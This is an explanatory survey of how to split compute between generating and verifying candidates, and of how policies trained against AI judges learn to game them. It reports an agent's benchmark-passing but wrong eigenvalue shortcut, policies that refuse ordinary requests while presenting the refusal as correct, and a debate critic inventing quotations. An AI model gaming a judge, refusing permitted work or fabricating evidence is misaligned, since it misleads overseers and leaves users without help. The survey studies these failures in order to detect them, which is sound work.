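A scalar reward model takes little compute to run because it generates no text. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained one with 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took 24 minutes on one processor, and scoring them took 1.7 seconds. Checking all 32 twice with Heimdall, the long-reasoning judge from Shi and Jin, took 57 minutes.

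The cheap scores were not reliable enough to choose a winner on their own:

| Method, with 32 candidates | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scalar score | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Majority vote | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Vote weighted by scalar score | 68.8% | 65.0% |

The weighted vote adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.5 each, two give 15 and score 0.9 each, and one gives 40 and scores 0.99. A majority vote picks 12 and best-of-N picks 40. The weighted vote picks 15, because its scores total 1.8, compared with 1.5 for 12 and 0.99 for 40. A single overrated solution can't win unless the other answers have little support.

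Montgomery and colleagues compared methods that combine the vote with scalar scores to one that combines it with Heimdall's verdicts. With just under 14 minutes per problem, the scalar methods led by 15.3 points. By the paper's timings, they could generate and score 16 candidates in that time, while Heimdall could check no more than two. At about 16 minutes, Heimdall could check four, and the lead shrank to 2.8 points. Heimdall did better only with more than 22.5 minutes per problem.

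Heimdall takes longer than the scalar model partly because it has about 20 times as many parameters. A small generative judge would narrow the gap, though its verdicts might be less accurate. The weighted vote also needs answers that software can match, so it can't be applied directly to essays or proofs.

Cheap scores can also help decide which candidates should get an expensive check, such as a long test suite. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, worked out the cheapest way to find a candidate that passes a check, treating the check as always right. The system should check a candidate only if its chance of passing, h, is above a threshold t that satisfies

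c_v × E[max(h − t, 0)] = t × c_g

c_g is the compute needed to generate and score one candidate, c_v is the compute needed for a check, and E is the average over candidates. The expected total compute is c_v / t.

Suppose generating a candidate uses 1 unit of the budget and checking one uses 10. One candidate in ten gets a high score and has a 50% chance of passing, while the others have a 5% chance. The threshold for checking is then a 25% chance of passing, so the system should check only the high-scoring candidates. Finding one that passes takes 40 units on average, compared with 116 if the system checks every candidate.

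In practice, these chances aren't known in advance. The method from Dughmi and colleagues starts with a small pool and a few checks, then enlarges both in stages, always checking the highest-scoring candidates first. Solving every problem in the test with the best fixed numbers of candidates and checks took 2.5 times this method's budget on competition mathematics and 5.1 times on programming. The method assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, so it would do worse if the highest scores were unreliable.

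### Planning from a pilot

*NOVA* (2026) notes that no universal formula can divide a budget between generation and verification without a model of how candidates are ranked. Iyengar's planner, called SPLIT, estimates what it needs from a labelled pilot:

1. Draw about 32 samples for each task, and record which are correct and what the verifier returned for each.
2. Estimate how solve rates vary between tasks, how far different models fail on the same tasks, and how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong candidates. For a judge that will make several calls, also estimate how far its calls on one candidate agree.
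3. List the configurations that the budget allows. Each one specifies the models, the share of candidates from each, and either the number of checks or the threshold.
4. Use the success formula to predict the average success of each configuration, and choose the highest.

The number of candidates in the third step is B / (c + kv), rounded down, where B is the compute budget per task, c the compute used to generate a candidate, v the compute used for a check, and k the number of checks on each candidate. If a judge call uses as much compute as generating a candidate, a budget equal to the compute for 64 candidates allows 32 candidates with one check each, or six with nine checks each.

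Iyengar made plans using half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. The table gives each plan's regret, the number of percentage points it fell below the best configuration in hindsight. One column applies the exponents from Singhi and colleagues.

| Tasks and verifier | Planner | Planner assuming independent errors | Singhi exponents | Another fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | 1.69 | 11.95 | 12.35 (strongest model) |
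| CodeContests, simulated verifier | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.99 (strongest model) |
| CodeContests, real tests | 0.62 | 1.46 | – | 0.94 (strongest model) |
| MATH-500, judges | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 1.69 (always nine calls) |
| GPQA, judges | 0.11 | 0.53 | 1.20 | 3.84 (always nine calls) |
| SWE-bench Verified, judge | 0.33 | – | – | 2.62 (threshold of 0.5) |

The two 12-point losses on MATH overstate the rules' weakness, because both rules choose Llama-3-70B even at the smallest budgets, which are too small for even one sample from it, so they submit nothing. The planner instead draws three samples from the 8-billion-parameter model and reaches 36%. A developer would notice an empty submission and switch to the smaller model too. On CodeContests with real tests, the planner leads the strongest-model rule by only about 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

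On GPQA, making nine judge calls per candidate raises success when the number of candidates is fixed. But when calls and candidates shared a budget, always making nine calls was the worst rule, because it left too few candidates. Always making one call also lost 2.6 points. The best number of calls depended on the budget.

Assuming that errors were independent multiplied the regret by between 1.2 and 4.8. The assumption overstates the benefit of a second model or another judge call, so the planner uses too many of them. On SWE-bench Verified, the planner also had to account for the judge being more lenient on easy issues. When it used a single pair of acceptance rates for all issues, it set too strict a threshold for 16 attempts, and its regret rose from 0.33 to 2.36, almost as bad as the fixed threshold.

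The planner doesn't always do best. The Singhi exponents did slightly better in two rows of the table. When larger models cost little or nothing extra per token, always using the strongest model beat the planner by about half a point on CodeContests. On SWE-bench Verified, the planner's forecasts of best-of-N were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a power law fitted to the pilot.

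Inaccurate forecasts can still produce good plans, because the planner only has to rank the configurations correctly. On MATH, the planner's largest forecast error averaged 11 points, but its regret was only 0.54, since most of the error affected every configuration alike. The predicted success rate is useful for comparing plans but too inaccurate to promise to users.

### When to stop

All of these plans fix the number of candidates in advance. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, the system can instead stop at the first acceptance, because later accepted candidates are no more likely to be correct. In the threshold example, the strict verifier then reaches its 82% after an average of 4.6 candidates instead of 16. With best-of-N, stopping early can miss a later candidate with a higher score.

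Iyengar simulated this rule on CodeContests. Stopping at the first acceptance used 5–25% less of the budget, with about the same success. Using the leftover budget on unsolved tasks raised success by about half a point on average, which matched the best fixed plan chosen in hindsight. The gain was small partly because none of the models ever solved most of the tasks.

Giving up on such tasks would free more of the budget. The tests by Dughmi and colleagues left out problems with no correct sample, on which their method would have kept searching indefinitely. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studied how to divide attempts among many tasks when some may be hopeless. If a policy solves a task with probability p on each attempt, then one more attempt after k others raises the chance of solving it by

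p(1 − p)^k

A 16th attempt at a task raises the chance of solving it most when each attempt has a 1 in 16 chance of success, where it adds 2.4 percentage points. It adds 0.1 points when that chance is 0.1%, and almost nothing when it is 50%. The best plan therefore gives the most attempts to tasks of intermediate difficulty, but at least 13 of the 221 papers that Bae surveyed give the most attempts to the hardest tasks.

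Giving harder tasks more attempts works well when the budget is large relative to the tasks' difficulty. Bae tested several such rules without a verifier, giving each rule the tasks' true solve rates. When the number of attempts per task times the average solve rate was 4 or more, the best rule achieved at least half of the possible gain over dividing attempts equally. When that product was 1.5 or less, it achieved at most 13% of the possible gain. Bae did not test values between 1.5 and 4.

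With a verifier, the default is to try the unsolved tasks in turn. More elaborate policies did no better unless they had information about which tasks the model could solve. The best source of this information was a related model's past results on the same tasks. Bae used these results with Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible solve rate at random for each unsolved task and tries the task with the highest draw. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, this raised the share of MATH problems that Pythia-1.4B solved from 14% to 27%.

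The gain depended on how well the past results matched the current model's solve rates, and it disappeared when the rank correlation between them fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. Difficulty ratings by strong models were barely good enough for the Pythia models, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.40, and added at most 1.7 points. On a set of problems that a newer model mostly solved, relying on past results lowered the share solved by 4.2 points because the policy neglected the few hard problems. Blending the past results with the average over all tasks removed that loss.

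False acceptances can also remove most of the gain. When the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers, the improvement for Pythia-1.4B fell from 11.1 points to 0.6. At that rate, a task the model cannot solve has a 56% chance of a false acceptance within 16 attempts. Taking tasks in turn then also ends attempts on such tasks, but only by submitting wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The largest gains were for small, old models, so the size of the effect on current models is unknown.

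### From measurements to a decision

The labelled pilot can show which change to try first:

| What the pilot shows | What to try |
|---|---|
| Coverage is still rising at the planned number of candidates, and success rises with it | Draw more candidates |
| Coverage has levelled off, but a second model solves tasks that the first does not | Spend part of the budget on the second model |
| The judge accepts wrong candidates on some calls and rejects them on most | Use three to five checks per candidate, if the budget still allows enough candidates |
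| The judge accepts the same wrong candidates on nearly every call | Use a different verifier, since more calls will not help |
| Nearly every task has an accepted candidate, but many of these are wrong | Make the threshold stricter |
| The verifier often rejects every candidate, or there are only one or two | Lower the threshold, or submit the highest-scoring candidate |
| Software can match the answers, and a majority vote is still improving | Draw more candidates, and weight the vote by a scalar score |
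| The vote has levelled off well below coverage | Add checks by a generative judge |
| A related model's past results predict which tasks are solvable, and false acceptances are rare | Leave the least promising tasks until last |

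## Giving the judge new evidence, and judging outputs trained to please it

A judge that accepts the same wrong candidate on every call may need information that its input doesn't contain. Suppose an agent has to write a report to a file, and its transcript shows the command that saved the file but not the file's contents. If 70% of runs with transcripts like this one succeed, a judge that sees only the transcript can be right about them at most 70% of the time, however many times it judges each one. Opening the file would show whether the run succeeded.

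*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes two kinds of evidence that a judge may lack. One is the state of the world after the agent's work, such as files, database records and the results of running code. The other is outside facts. A system can get both by using its computation for tests, inspections and searches instead of further judgments. For program A in the earlier example, one run on an empty input would be more useful than a sixth judgment.

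*OpenComputer* (2026) measured the difference on 120 tasks in desktop software. A judge working from the record of the agent's actions agreed with human verdicts on 95 tasks, while a program that read the software's internal state agreed on 113. Some mistakes are almost invisible on screen, such as typing two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. But someone has to write such a program in advance.

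### How Agent-as-a-Verifier gathers evidence

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, have language models devise the checks for each task. The models work in six separate roles, and an ordinary program computes the verdict from their results, so no model can pass a candidate on its own authority. The process has six steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** One model breaks the agent's record and final answer into statements that could be false, and notes which ones depend on others. It finishes before any check runs, so the results can't influence the choice of claims.
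2. **Derive the requirements.** A second model lists what must hold for each claim to be true. For the final claim, that the task is complete, it sees only the task statement and some basic information about the starting files. It never sees the candidate's account, so the candidate can't substitute an easier goal, such as passing the tests provided.
3. **Challenge the requirements.** A critic looks for a case that meets every requirement but fails the task, or one that completes the task but breaks a requirement. The system can revise the list over several rounds.
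4. **Run the checks.** One model proposes a procedure, such as a test or a calculation, and another carries it out on a copy of the agent's files.
5. **Audit the evidence.** Another model decides whether each check was adequate and properly done, and can order a repeat.
6. **Compute the verdict.** The program rates the candidate as verified, supported, partial, unverified or refuted, in descending order.

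A check that crashes never counts in the candidate's favour. If a required check can't run in the available environment, the best possible rating is "partial". If all the evidence comes from the agent's own log, the system abstains and rates the candidate "unverified".

### The comparison on Terminal-Bench

Sun and colleagues tested the system on five recorded runs for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They replayed the recorded commands to rebuild the files each run had left. All five runs succeeded on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, so the choice of run mattered only for the other 36. The baseline was LLM-as-a-Verifier, which scores transcripts.

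| Method | Verifier model | 36 mixed pools | All 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript scoring | GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 | 74 |
| Transcript scoring with token probabilities | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 28 | about 78 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 | 80 |
| Perfect choice | – | 36 | 86 |

With the same model, gathering evidence solved six more tasks, half of the 12 that transcript scoring had missed. It solved only about two more than the best published version of transcript scoring.

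The count also includes tasks where a successful run ties with a failed one for first place, although a real system would have to pick one of them. If 12 of the 30 successes were two-way ties between a good run and a bad one, picking at random would solve 24 tasks on average, the same as transcript scoring. With only five possible verdicts, ties are likely. The paper's main text describes breaking ties by the number of optional requirements violated, but an appendix describes using the share of requirements verified, so it is hard to infer how many ties remain.

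The two methods also used very different amounts of computation. Agent-as-a-Verifier took tens of minutes per run, whereas transcript scoring took seconds per comparison, with about five comparisons per task. The result therefore can't show which method is better given equal computation.

The six misses had three causes, with two tasks each:

- The verifier approved a failed run because it had treated the agent's own output as the truth. In one case it checked a recovered database against the agent's repaired copy.
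- It rejected the only successful run after reading the task too literally. One program imported a standard Python module that the task hadn't listed.
- It couldn't run the decisive check. One task needed an image model that wasn't available in the test environment.

Using a stronger model in every role corrected some other errors, but the stronger model still approved the circular database check and rejected the extra import. A model still selects what to test, and running a check only helps if it tests the right thing.

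### A solution that passed the benchmark but failed the task

One Terminal-Bench task requires fast code to find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue λ and its eigenvector v, which must satisfy Av = λv. One agent wrote a shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices. After testing 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one for which the shortcut failed because rounding had erased a small difference between two very large numbers. The second entries of Av and λv should have matched, but one was 0.53 and the other was 0.

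This code had received full marks on the benchmark. The benchmark's two correctness tests share one random matrix per size, and its speed test generates 100 more per size but never checks the answers. Sun and colleagues call the solution reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score is supposed to measure. It could also have been an ordinary bug, although the agent kept the shortcut after its own stress test reported a failure on a 2 × 2 matrix. The comparison above also used the benchmark's grades as its answer key, so a verifier that correctly rejects a run like this can lose credit for doing so.

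The verifier can also report failed checks to an agent while the agent is working. With this feedback, the same agent solved 11 of 12 hard mathematics problems, up from 8, 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, and 45 of 50 tasks on reproducing software vulnerabilities, up from 37. Each task had only one attempt per condition, and verification made the runs take about ten times as long. Some of the gain may have come from the extra work the agent did when the system sent it back to the task.

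### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A critic can point to a specific flaw for the judge to check, even if it has no more information than the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when this works. A strong model answered programming problems or logic puzzles. Another copy of it, as critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. A weaker judge then labelled the answer correct or incorrect. In the baseline, called consultancy, the first model argued for its own answer and there was no critic.

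They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. They also read transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

| Critic and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
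| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that gained, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected correct answers about as often as before. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. The size of the gain is less certain, because a simpler judge prompt cut it from 14.0 points to 7.3 for the larger Qwen pair.

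In the two pairs that didn't gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's statement instead of checking it. With only five pairs, the experiment can't separate these two causes from each other or from general ability, since the three successful pairs were also the most capable.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case of each kind. In the first, a program had to build a tree with a given total of subtree sizes, but it accepted some impossible totals. The judge approved the program until the critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes can't have a total below five. The judge then worked through an example with a total of three and changed its verdict. In the second, the critic correctly reported that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge rejected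 the objection because it wrongly believed the code handled that case separately. Running the program on 0 would have exposed the error.

They advise developers to first test, on a small labelled sample, whether the critic classifies answers more accurately than the judge does alone. If it does, the developer should run some short debates and read them to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If either test fails, more rounds of argument are unlikely to help.

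In the successful pairs, judges who saw the critique scored within three points of the critic. A developer who trusts the critic could therefore use its verdict directly, without running the judge. Keeping the judge makes sense when people have more reason to trust the weaker judge than the stronger critic.

### When the policy learns from the judge

So far the candidates have come from a fixed policy. Best-of-N can favour outputs that the judge overrates, but it doesn't make the policy produce more of them. When a judge's scores serve as training rewards, each update makes highly scored outputs more likely. A kind of mistake that is rare at first can become common if the judge keeps accepting it, so the judge's accuracy on a fixed test set may not hold for outputs from later in training.

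Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tracked this in small models trained on school mathematics. The judges labeled each solution correct or incorrect without seeing a reference answer or writing out any reasoning. The table follows a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that started with 61% accuracy on held-out problems.

| Source of reward | False acceptance rate at the start | False acceptance rate in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
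|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 56% | 98% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 36% | 78% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 22% | 54% | 61% |
| Answer key | – | – | 65% |

The larger judges were more robust, but none improved the policy's accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Across the 12 policy-judge pairs that Wang tested, the false acceptance rate rose 30% of the way from its starting value to 100% within 13 to 49 training steps, on average.

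### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges as rewards

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, published in March 2026, tested whether judges that reason give better rewards on general requests with no checkable answer. The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores from 0 to 9. Most of the reasoning judges, but none of the non-reasoning ones, also learned to imitate its written reasoning. The smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies, and the gold-standard judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

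The table compares each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge before policy training, where 100 is perfect, with what happened to the policies.

| Judge used for rewards | Agreement before training | Gold-standard scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Also showed reward hacking |
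| 8B, reasoning learned only by reinforcement | 86.0 | Also showed reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement on the fixed test set poorly predicted the results of training against it. The judge with the highest agreement still led to reward hacking, while the one with the lowest produced policies that the gold-standard judge rated highly. Nearly every policy earned almost the maximum reward from its own training judge, so that reward couldn't be used to detect reward hacking either. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

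The reasoning judges were less successful than they first appeared. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained this way and found that it had learned to mislead the gold-standard judge too. It declined ordinary requests and added text that presented the refusal as the right response. Changing the judge's instructions didn't solve the problem. A version of this policy also won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The experiment shows that training with reasoning judges can produce a policy that satisfies a stronger judge without giving users better answers.

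Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, help to explain why a judge's test accuracy predicts so little. Training can reinforce a bad output only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. The expected number of rewarded examples per step is

N × p × f

where N is the number of outputs per step, p the share that have a particular flaw, and f the rate at which the judge accepts that flaw. With 256 outputs per step, a flaw that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears once in 10,000 outputs earns a reward about once every 43 steps. A flaw that the judge accepts only half the time but that appears in 1% of outputs earns one in most steps.

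In all 12 main runs where a policy exploited a flaw, it first exploited the flaw with the highest value of this product. The acceptance rate alone predicted the first flaw in only six. Lyu and colleagues had taught the policies these flaws beforehand, and policies without that preparation exploited none within 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which flaw a policy is likely to exploit first, but not how often exploitation happens in ordinary training.

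*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found less reward hacking when judges were more accurate, but real judges did worse than idealised judges with the same accuracy.

### Using a critic during training

A critic that trains alongside the policy can adapt as the policy changes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash model both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. If the judge gave a solution a reward of r, the critique earned 1 − r.

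Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With one, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic. The versions with and without a critic both averaged eight judgments of every solution, but accuracy still fell without the critic.

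The critic also used manipulative tactics on the judge. In early experiments it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, some critiques relied on capital letters and exaggerated claims, and the critic invented quotations when the judge was deliberately weakened. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter article about the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this behavior because the finished system keeps only the first answer and discards the debate. They acknowledge that a word limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

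### What to measure again during training

The most important safeguard is a set of tasks with known answers that never contribute to the reward. A second judge is a poor substitute. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a policy on its own judgments of school mathematics, without letting it write out its reasoning. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. A panel of three judges from different developers unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

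| What to measure | When | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's accuracy on the reserved tasks | Every 5 steps at first, then every 10 | The reward rises but accuracy doesn't |
| False acceptance rate on the policy's latest wrong answers | At the same checks | The rate keeps rising |
| True acceptance rate on its latest correct answers | At the same checks | The judge starts rejecting good work |
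| A sample of the highest-scoring outputs, read by people | When the reward jumps, and before release | Text aimed at the judge instead of the task |

The first interval follows Wang, who measured accuracy every five steps up to step 50 and every ten after that. Lyu and colleagues also checked every ten steps. Checking every 100 steps would have missed the start of the problem in all of Wang's pairings. But step sizes differ between systems, so a developer should do a short trial run to see how quickly the false acceptance rate changes. Checks also need to continue to the end of training, because the misleading outputs in the March study took hold only after 700 to 1,000 steps.

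The number of reserved tasks limits what these checks can detect. If a policy gets 61% of 200 problems right, only 78 wrong answers remain for measuring the false acceptance rate, and the standard error can be nearly six percentage points. The checks could then detect a rise from 22% to 54%, but not a rise of five points.

If the rate climbs, the developer can return to a version of the policy saved before the rise and change the judge before continuing. The developer can also use the wrong answers that the judge newly accepts to test or retrain it. On problems the judge can solve, making it commit to its own answer before it uses the candidate's also helps. In Zhou's experiment, this cut the false acceptance rate from 71.9% to 1.2%, whereas just telling the judge to recompute the answer left the rate at 71.9%.
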